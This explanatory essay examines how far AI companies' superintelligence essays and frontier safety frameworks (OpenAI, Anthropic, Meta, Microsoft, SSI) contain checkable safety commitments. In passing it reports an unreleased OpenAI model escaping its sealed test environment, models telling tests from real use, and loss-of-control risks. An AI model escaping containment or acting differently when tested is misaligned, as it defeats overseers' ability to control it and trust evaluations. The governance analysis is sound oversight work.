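# Executive essays on superintelligence and the safety commitments they contain

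## What a safety plan contains and what a vision essay does

Since 2025 the heads of several AI companies have published essays about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo people at almost every mental task. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" in a letter of July 2025, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued for a "humanist" kind that November. Meta published a second essay in August 2026, and Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct that September. In these texts the companies explain what the technology is for and why they should build it, and assure readers that it will be safe. Critics say the companies are offering branding in place of plans. To judge that charge, a reader needs to know a few terms and how to tell a promise that binds a company from one that does not.

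### Five terms

Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all mental tasks. A chess program on a phone beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else, whereas a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in law, chemistry, sales and most other mental work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use a slightly stricter definition that covers any cognitive work, and warn that other authors define the term differently. A reader therefore has to check what the executive means by the word in each essay.

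Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A system can follow an instruction literally and still miss what they wanted. Containment limits what a system can do or reach, whatever its goals are. For instance, engineers might run it in a sealed test environment with no internet connection. Containment may still hold if alignment fails, but an unaligned system is safe only as long as it cannot get past those limits.

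Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes the next AI systems more capable, so that each gain contributes to the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives AI that speeds up AI research as an example of how progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030. This makes safety plans harder to write, because tests and safeguards designed for one model may be out of date when its successor arrives.

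Open weights are a model's trained parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, released so that anyone can run the model and change it. The companies often call this open source. A developer that releases weights cannot recall them or stop others from removing the model's safeguards. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed ones.

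### Two kinds of document

A vision essay is a public text, signed by a company's leader, about what advanced AI should be for and why that company should build it. Members of the public want to know what will happen to their work and their children, investors look for a market, engineers considering a job offer look for a mission, and lawmakers look for reasons to regulate or to hold off. Its statements have to be fairly general to satisfy all these readers, but that is not a fault in itself. An executive who argues publicly about the purpose of superintelligence gives citizens something to dispute, which few engineering documents do.

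A safety plan has a narrower use. It states what a developer will do about named risks, when, by what measure, and who will check. Engineers need it when a test gives a bad result, and outsiders need it to check whether the company kept its promises. The usual form is the frontier safety framework, a company policy that requires safeguards or a halt if the company's strongest models show dangerous capabilities. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025 and adds that most such risk management is still voluntary.

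It is fair to object to holding an essay to the standard of a plan, since a chief executive's letter need not contain thresholds and test protocols if the company has published them elsewhere. The serious charge is that a company uses the essay as a substitute for a plan when it has no plan, or none for the risk the essay describes. Judging that requires reading the company's other documents as well as the essay.

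METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of company policies. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had promised a framework but had not published one by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Meta and Microsoft had both published frameworks before their essays appeared, so the lack of a threshold in the essays does not mean that the companies have no plan. It is still unclear how much the frameworks cover. A policy about weapons and hacking, for example, would not support a promise that people will keep control of a superintelligence.

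### Six questions for a commitment

Here, a commitment is a statement specific enough that an outsider could later tell whether the company kept it. Six questions help identify commitments in the essays: who acts, what they do, what triggers the action, how they measure the trigger, who checks, and what happens if they don't act. The questions condense a set of public promises and a comparison of what companies wrote down afterwards, but no company has signed up to the list as such.

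The promises date from 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Meta and Microsoft, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Ministers announced the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs and a closing note on definitions.

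The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of the frameworks that companies then produced and counts how many contain each of nine elements. It is already slightly out of date, because it describes version 2.2 of the policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. The table compares the Seoul text and the nine elements against the six questions.

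| Question | What the Seoul signatories promised | Matching elements, and how many of 12 policies contain them (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | To assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Accountability: 12 |
| What do they do? | To apply safeguards and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all | Deployment safeguards: 12; security for model weights: 11; conditions for halting deployment: 9; conditions for halting development: 8 |
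| What triggers it? | To set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Capability thresholds: 9 |
| How do they measure the trigger? | To assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training, against thresholds that someone can assess | Timing of tests: 9; tests that draw out a model's full abilities: 7 |
| Who checks? | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | Accountability, internal or external: 12 |
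| What follows if they do not do it? | To explain publicly any change of approach | No separate element; provisions for updating the policy: 12 |

Every policy has safeguards for deployment, but a third of them lack a condition for halting development. METR also records only whether an element is present, even if it is weak. For example, xAI set a condition that its models must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, before release. Anyone with the test results can check that, but a model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time would pass. Similarly, the six questions can be used to identify promises that someone could hold a company to, but a reader still has to judge whether those promises are demanding enough.

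The Seoul text is weak on outside checking, as the words "if at all" show. Yet a company that measures its own model against its own threshold has an interest in the result. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from the University of Oxford, includes a warning that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. The survey also favours thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. The Seoul signatories accepted no penalty for failure. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the agreement in the UK government's announcement and said that regulation would have to accompany it.

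### One promise, worked through

Suppose a developer is about to train a model with strong skills in biology, and its chief executive writes, "We will be careful." This statement fails on all six questions. It refers to the whole company but to no one in particular, and it doesn't commit the company to any specific act. No event triggers it, no test could show whether it was kept, no outsider has a role in it, and nothing happens if the company is careless.

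A company might write, "We will test our models rigorously and release them only when they are safe." This promise names two actions, testing models and withholding them, and seems to set a condition for release. But the company decides what "safe" means, and can do so after seeing the test results.

A third version reads, "If tests show capability X, we will not release the model until Y, as checked by Z." Holden Karnofsky described this pattern, the if-then commitment, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his example, X is the ability to give a malicious person advice good enough for a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. In his notes, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a substantial chance could mean more than 10 percent. Y requires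 that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. Z could be an outside "red team", which tries to defeat the safeguards and approves them only if it fails.

This version specifies an action, a trigger, a way to measure the trigger and someone to check. It still identifies who acts only as "we", which the developer could fix by naming the officer who signs off on the release. It also doesn't state what happens if the company releases the model anyway. The developer could add that Z will publish its findings regardless, or a law could add a fine.

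Testing whether a model has reached X is also difficult. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Developers instead use substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless organism or, far more often, sets of questions easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the easy questions is probably a long way from X, but one that does well might or might not be close. Carnegie Endowment's primer therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests show that X is near. Tests can also underestimate a model, because testers may prompt it badly and because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report in the International AI Safety Report.

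Karnofsky reserves the pattern for risks that a developer can prevent in advance, and thinks harms that build up through many small incidents may call for monitoring and response instead. It would be unfair, for example, to fault an essay for having no tripwire for slowly growing dependence on AI companions.

### Promises that nobody can break

An executive who writes "we will be careful" may mean it, but the promise rules out so little that no later event would clearly show it had been broken. A company can call itself careful whether it tests a model for a week or a year. It can even skip the tests and still call itself careful, if a rival is about to launch and it judges delay to be the greater danger.

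A sentence like that is not much help inside the company either, because a safety engineer who wants a delay cannot point to it. Anthropic (2026) credited the specific rules in its own policy with creating internal pressure, saying that its staff built more accurate filters for chemical and biological weapons content to comply with them.

A specific promise, by contrast, can embarrass the people who made it if they don't keep it. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, Politico had reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, a finding repeated in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). A journalist could check whether the developers had kept their promise because they had agreed to do a particular thing at a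 particular time.

Some of the people who tried this much precision now argue against it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first policy, of 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also doubted that one company could put the most demanding safeguards in place alone. It now publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress towards them. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic,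 had advocated the change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that he considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

Readers who had relied on the pause objected. In the discussion under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of risk policy to change drastically, and that his earlier writing had allowed for escape clauses in case a less scrupulous rival pulled ahead.

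The commenter is right that if a company can rewrite a promise at will, there is no good answer to what happens when the company doesn't keep it. But people could argue about the change only because the old policy was specific. Anthropic had named a condition and an action, so in 2026 everyone could see what it had withdrawn and weigh its reasons. If it had only promised in 2023 to be careful, there would have been no specific commitment to withdraw. The new policy still contains some checkable promises, including one to publish a risk report every three to six months.

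## Earlier essays by AI executives and a promise that could be checked

Executives were writing about superintelligence well before Meta's 2025 letter, and one company included a number in its promise. The history starts in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, with OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote the essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". He treated superintelligence as a later stage of the same development.

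### Caution at a later date

Altman argued that OpenAI should release a series of increasingly strong models, so that people and governments could learn from the weak ones before the strong ones arrived and nobody would have to get everything right at the first attempt. He thought stopping development for good was neither possible nor desirable. He said OpenAI would become more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. If the dangers of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits, it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment", but he did not say how anyone would recognise that point.

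Altman was more definite about the company's structure. OpenAI capped its shareholders' returns to give them less reason to risk a catastrophe for profit, and a nonprofit governed the business and could override it. He also wrote that developers like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised to give more detail later that year.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often writes about AI, replied in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagined ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change. The company has consulted the leading environmentalists, calls prevention its core value and promises to do all they ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist would be pleased at first, then wonder why the company treats the threat as a future one and whether it will keep pumping oil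 until then. Altman's essay left Alexander with the same doubts, as OpenAI had not apologised for its work so far and did not plan to stop.

The comparison has a weakness, which Alexander takes up himself. Every half degree of warming does harm, whereas AI may do little harm until it reaches some dangerous level, so a company could build amusing chatbots now and start worrying later. His answer is that the chatbots "burn timeline". They attract money and talent, progress speeds up, and the people working on alignment have less time to finish. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave those researchers eight years instead of twenty. (He suspected the forecasters of overreacting.)

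He also did not think Altman's case for gradual release supported what OpenAI was doing. A gradualist would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and it planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasoning, so he supplied better arguments on its behalf. A careful company with a two-year lead might do best to use it just before dangerous systems appear, when researchers would have something worth studying. If developers find the easy improvements in algorithms early, later progress will depend on buying more chips, which is slow and hard to hide. An early accident with a weak system might also frighten governments into acting in time. He doubted all of this.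 Rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so no lead had lasted. The alignment researchers he talked to already had plenty of work to do on existing models. Every version of the plan also required companies that were racing now to act responsibly later, and to use their lead for safety when they could be selling products.

OpenAI's later conduct counts somewhat against Alexander's pessimism. In August 2026 the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. But it did so after an unreleased model had escaped its sealed test environment, and nobody could have predicted from the 2023 essay that this would be the occasion for a pause.

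Despite his suspicion, Alexander thought critics should thank OpenAI and try to hold it to the text. The company had volunteered what looked like commitments. Public opinion could enforce some of them and the courts perhaps others, and other developers might follow its example. He liked a clause in OpenAI's charter that commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Alexander asked who would judge the odds, what would count as AGI and which rivals would qualify. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer triggers and responses so that nobody could change them later. He would still find it a little strange for an oil company to bind itself legally to change course at 1.5 degrees of warming, but he would consider that promise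 meaningful.

OpenAI did publish triggers that December, in the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. But they concern dangerous abilities in its own models and do not settle his questions about the charter.

### A fifth of the computing power

By then OpenAI had made a more exact promise. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike announced a research team that they would lead together. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it might lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way to steer or control it. The company trained its models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people cannot reliably judge a system much cleverer than they are.

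Their plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. The team would use AI to help people evaluate work they could not judge unaided, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. They hoped to solve the core technical problems in four years, and added in a footnote that, to count as a success, the solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety community.

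OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", for use over a period of four years. Compute is the industry's word for computing power, in practice time on specialised chips, and every team in an AI company wants more of it. Leike posted at the time that 20 percent was "not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

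The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, Leike resigned within days, and the company dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research efforts, as Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune, citing Bloomberg. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI had never allocated the promised computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team had received a far smaller share through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one,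 but one source said the shortage had delayed its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. But all of them agreed that the team never got anything close to 20 percent.

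OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had answered Leike in general terms. They thanked him, said that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model, and emphasised testing models under development. OpenAI defended the reorganisation by saying that alignment researchers would now work inside the main research arm instead of separately. Holmes took that defence seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The new structure may well be a better way to organise research, but it does not explain the missing chips.

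### What the number was worth

On the six questions, the pledge does far better than anything in Altman's essay until it comes to measurement.

| Question | The pledge of July 2023 | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | OpenAI, with a team under two named leaders | Yes |
| What do they do? | Dedicate computing power to aligning superintelligence | Yes |
| What triggers it? | Nothing has to: the four years begin at once | Yes, by a date |
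| How do they measure it? | As 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, with no schedule or method of counting | In part |
| Who checks? | Nobody outside the company | No |
| What follows if they do not do it? | Nothing | No |

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, then by the time the company dissolved the team, ten months in, it would have owed the project about 17 units on the first reading, about 4 on the second and perhaps 1 on the third.

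The team never came near 20 percent, but that doesn't by itself show a broken promise. On the slower readings, most of the computing power was not yet due, and the four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI had also dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and had written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could try to count alignment work done elsewhere in the company. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because a company that meant to spend a fifth of its chips on a problem would probably not keep turning down the group it had called its "chief basic research bet".

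Insiders were best placed to check the promise because only they could see the budget, but they had financial reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

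Even so, the figure was specific enough that a reporter could ask six people about it. But the answer came after both leaders had left and the team no longer existed. If OpenAI had published the number of chip-hours every quarter and had an auditor confirm it, a shortfall would probably have shown by the end of 2023, while the researchers could still have used the computing power.

OpenAI's nonprofit, which Altman cited as a safeguard in February 2023, is a useful comparison because outsiders had power over what happened to it. In autumn 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit now holds 26 percent of it, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, lists the terms that the attorneys general of California and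 Delaware negotiated for the change. Under them, the nonprofit kept control and had a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist, about six weeks before the deadline.

The campaigners object that only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors are now separate from the company's board, so almost the same people guard both the mission and the investors' returns. They are right that the condition required little. But OpenAI did what it had agreed to do by the agreed date, and anyone could see that it had. A board seat is also much easier for a company to provide than a fifth of its chips, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit for OpenAI's compliance.

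### Alignment after the pledge

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI (Hetzner, 2024). Its only aim is to build safe superintelligence. In its short founding statement, the company says it will advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

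The founders offer no way to measure safety and capability on the same scale, which someone would need in order to tell whether safety is ahead. They also do not define superintelligence or safety. A year earlier, Sutskever had put his name to a method, a deadline and a standard of success, but the new statement has none of these. Instead, the founders argue that a company with a single goal and no product cycle can protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. This argument is at least relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI, where Leike said products had taken priority over safety.

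Outsiders have had little chance to see whether it works. By late August 2026 the company had published no research in two years, and its website had long held only its mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. More was known about its resources. It had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and in July it secured access to Nvidia's latest computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

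Some of the silence is reasonable, since a company that sells nothing has no release decisions for outsiders to examine. But even before a launch, thieves could steal a model or it could get out of its test environment, so the company could usefully describe its precautions against both. Outsiders can already check one part of the statement, the founders' promise of "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In August 2026 an investor, Gavin Baker, said that a first model was due that month. If the company released something short of superintelligence, anyone could tell that the plan had changed.

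*Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, contains no safety promise. It describes a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". Amodei avoids the word superintelligence. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for weeks and runs in millions of copies, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He discusses health, mental health, poverty, government and work, and thinks such systems might help defeat most diseases within five to ten years. He also explains what would limit them, such as the time it takes to grow cells or run a clinical trial.

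Amodei says he usually writes about risks rather than benefits because market forces will deliver most of the benefits, whereas people's choices can do a great deal to change the risks. He also worries that AI companies "come off like propagandists" when they praise their own technology. Critics later made a similar charge against Meta and Microsoft. In the essay, Amodei assumes that AI is aligned. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks".

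The essay did not have to serve as a plan, because Anthropic's separate safety policy explained what the company would do about those risks. That depends on the policy staying in force, however, and Anthropic has since withdrawn the commitment to pause that the policy then contained. The essay also bears on safety more than its opening suggests. Amodei recommends that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by "scaling quickly", and faster scaling leaves less time for the safety work he set aside. Since then, Anthropic has published the rewritten policy, with its regular risk reports, and Amodei has written a companion essay about the dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the companion essay consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and came away with a slightly better opinion of the company.

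Altman returned to the subject in June 2025, a few weeks before Meta's letter, with *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s and people to adapt, as they have before. On safety, he writes that "the best path forward might be" for the industry to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country.

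Altman defines alignment as a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". This is a larger aim than Sutskever and Leike's in 2023, which was for systems to follow human intent. Engineers can begin to test whether a model did what its user meant, but to test for Altman's version, somebody must first establish what humanity wants. He leaves that to a conversation that he says the world should start soon. His example of misalignment is still helpful. Social media feeds are good at predicting what keeps a person scrolling, and they exploit it against that person's long-term preferences.

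Altman does not explain how anyone would solve the alignment problem, who would judge whether they had, or what OpenAI would do if it could build superintelligence before then. He wrote only that this order of steps might be the best path. He could have made it a commitment by writing, "We will not offer superintelligence to the public until outside researchers accept our solution to alignment." OpenAI had already written most of the test for that commitment into the Superalignment footnote. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but objected that he was trying to convince readers that all would be well, when by default it would not be.

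In the last line of the essay, Altman hoped to scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". By July 2026 he was looking past superintelligence, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about "what is the next thing". The pause in training came the following month, when OpenAI also said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its use of computing power, according to Constantin (2026). The match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence, since the new figure is for monitoring and the 2023 pledge was for research on how to align a superintelligence. Both figures came from OpenAI itself.

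## The risk frameworks Meta and Microsoft had before their essays

Meta and Microsoft each published a frontier safety framework in February 2025, as they had promised at Seoul. That was five months before Zuckerberg's letter and nine months before Suleyman's essay. It is less clear that the frameworks covered the kind of system the essays describe, or that they required much of the companies. Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, and Meta revised its own that April, when it also released its Muse Spark model.

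### Starting from disasters or from abilities

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) starts from a disaster the company wants to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little training. Meta's experts, sometimes with outside help, then write threat scenarios, which describe how someone could use a model to cause it. For each scenario they list the skills the model would need, such as graduate-level biology and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts. Meta tests for those skills first and studies the model more closely if it has them.

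Meta will plan for a disaster only if it meets four conditions. Testers must be able to simulate a plausible route to it, the harm must be catastrophic, existing tools must be unable to cause it, and the damage must be immediate or beyond repair. In 2025 Meta found two areas that qualified: cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) starts from what a model can do. Microsoft tracked three abilities: helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out destructive cyberattacks, and "advanced autonomy", meaning expert-level work without supervision, including AI research. Capability-based and outcome-based thresholds are both respectable approaches. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls capability thresholds a "compelling compromise" and describes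 outcome-based ones as another way of linking a model to the harm it might cause.

Microsoft's process has two stages. In the first, staff screen a model on difficult tests of general skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. In 2025 they screened any model that the company expected to be at the frontier or that had used more than 10^26 computing operations in its main training run. A model that does unusually well goes on to a deeper assessment, in which testers fine-tune it and connect it to tools to bring out its full abilities. They then rate it low, medium, high or critical for each tracked ability. Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium. If the rating is high or critical, it must add safeguards until the model gets a medium or low rating in a new assessment.

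Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision based on a written recommendation, which must include an argument that the benefits outweigh any remaining risk. Microsoft also makes as plain a promise to stop as either company has made: if it finds "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause development and deployment until safeguards are sufficient.

### Meta's lower trigger and gentler response

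In April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changes the conditions for each risk level and the response to it.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Further development could "substantially contribute to" a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop with mitigations |
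| High | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario without enabling it: do not release | Deployment could "substantially contribute to" a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (now "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift: release | Relevant abilities but no substantial contribution: deploy |

Meta's old wording set a very high bar because a model uniquely enabled a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* whether the definition would exclude a model if another company's model could do the same, or if a few human experts could design the weapon themselves. Read literally, it excluded the model in both cases. The group also objected that a model had to have all the abilities on Meta's list, so one that supplied a single vital step might never reach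 the threshold.

"Substantially contribute" only requires the model to be a material factor, so more models should now count as high risk. Meta has also widened its main hacking scenario. In 2025 it covered only networks that were fully patched and protected by the best available practice, but it now covers networks with security typical for their kind.

The response has weakened less in substance than in wording. Meta records in its change log that "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". But under the 2025 version, Meta could already release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and could resume developing a critical one once it had adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it will continue developing a critical model only if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so it has to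 halt if nobody can build them.

However, Meta no longer says, as it did in 2025, that it would pause development while it investigated. Employees would notice a pause and might talk about it. The new summary table also has a vaguer condition for continuing, that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". Meta announced the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is a fair description of the trigger and the testing but harder to defend for the promise to stop.

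Meta has removed a procedure that its 2025 framework set out for models that reached the critical risk level. Staff were to look for any further obstacle between the scenario and the disaster. If they found one, they would add it to the framework as a new scenario, and the model could drop to high risk. In effect, Meta could change the criteria for critical risk after a model had met them. It can still revise its scenarios and reassess models, but this is no longer a set step when a model reaches the critical level.

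In both versions, Meta promises to protect the weights of models at the critical level from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The new promise for high-risk models has no such exception, so the guarantee is weaker for the more dangerous models.

The 2025 framework left decisions to "a leadership team", while the new one names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They set the risk level, and either of them can approve a release. Meta also promises a public report on each frontier release, covering test results, safeguards and the reasons for the decision, and a specification of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down. It is developing a protocol for employees to report breaches in confidence, but their reports ultimately go to an internal governance team and the same two officers, whose decisions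 an employee might be complaining about.

### Microsoft's revision

Microsoft changed its framework less. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) kept the four levels and the pause promise word for word and added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of abilities. Microsoft now screens models that fall under the frontier rules in laws such as those of the European Union, California and New York. It also screens any model it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used for the original, even if another company made it.

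Some of the timetable is looser. Microsoft used to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months and now does so when a model's risk profile materially changes, though it still does the screening every six months. It reviews the framework itself every twelve months instead of every six. But it must now publish material revisions within 30 days, where it previously promised to publish updates only "where appropriate". Microsoft also says more about outside testers, though its own staff who are independent of the development team decide when to bring them in.

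### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a new model can guide someone with a science degree but no specialist training through much of the work of making a known biological weapon. In trials, people using the model do much better than people with textbooks and the internet, though many still fail. A competitor already sells a model that helps about as much.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, this model would probably not be critical, because the competitor's product already makes the scenario possible. It would be high risk if it provided "significant uplift". Meta admitted in a footnote that testing could not yet produce definitive numbers for uplift, so senior staff would approve the final assessment. The company could release the model if they judged its help modest, but would hold it back until it had safeguards if they judged the help significant.

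Under the 2026 version, Meta's first tests are a sensitive screen that leads to closer study by experts. The model should be rated high risk, because it is clearly a material factor in one of the listed scenarios, helping people of moderate skill. The competitor's model also matters less, because Meta now treats an outcome as new if people could not achieve it "without access to general-purpose AI". However, Meta's definition of an uplift study still gives the comparison group access to existing AI models. Such a study might find that the model provides almost no extra help, and the two officers would have to decide which comparison to rely on.

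Meta gives numbers for its safeguards. Its illustrative pass mark uses BioTIER, a test made up of requests for information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use standard tricks to get round its refusals. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to one in five direct requests and three in five requests that use these tricks. Meta says it may demand more of more capable models, and it also requires "defensible evidence" that refusals are reliable. But the determined user in Karnofsky's example would choose to use such tricks, and Karnofsky wanted such people to fail reliably.

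Microsoft's framework classes a science graduate as a "medium-skilled actor" and rates a model high risk if it gives such a person "meaningful uplift" with a known weapon. It does not define "meaningful" with a number. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is young. That is reasonable, but two careful assessors could reach different ratings from the same trial. Assessors may also consider how much the model adds to tools already available, including open-weight models, so a competitor's product could lower the rating. After adding safeguards, staff would reassess the model and executives would weigh its benefits.

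The result changes if the user has a doctorate in the field. Microsoft rates "some assistance" to an expert with a known weapon as medium, and its higher levels for experts concern only novel weapons. If the framework is read literally, a model could greatly help an expert with a known weapon and still be fit to deploy. Meta covers this case with a scenario in which a well-resourced, highly skilled group obtains a high-impact agent and scales up production. Microsoft could answer that such people need less help, but the harm could be as great. Its executives would have to use their judgement to fill the gap.

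### Loss of control and AI that builds AI

Meta's 2025 framework had almost nothing about people losing control of an AI system. Meta said it focused on cyberattacks and weapons to avoid "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". The framework mentioned automated AI research only because it might improve a model's other abilities, and deception only because it might spoil the company's tests. When Zuckerberg published his letter that July, Meta therefore had a plan for cyberattacks and weapons but none for loss of control, so the charge of vision without a plan is correct on that risk.

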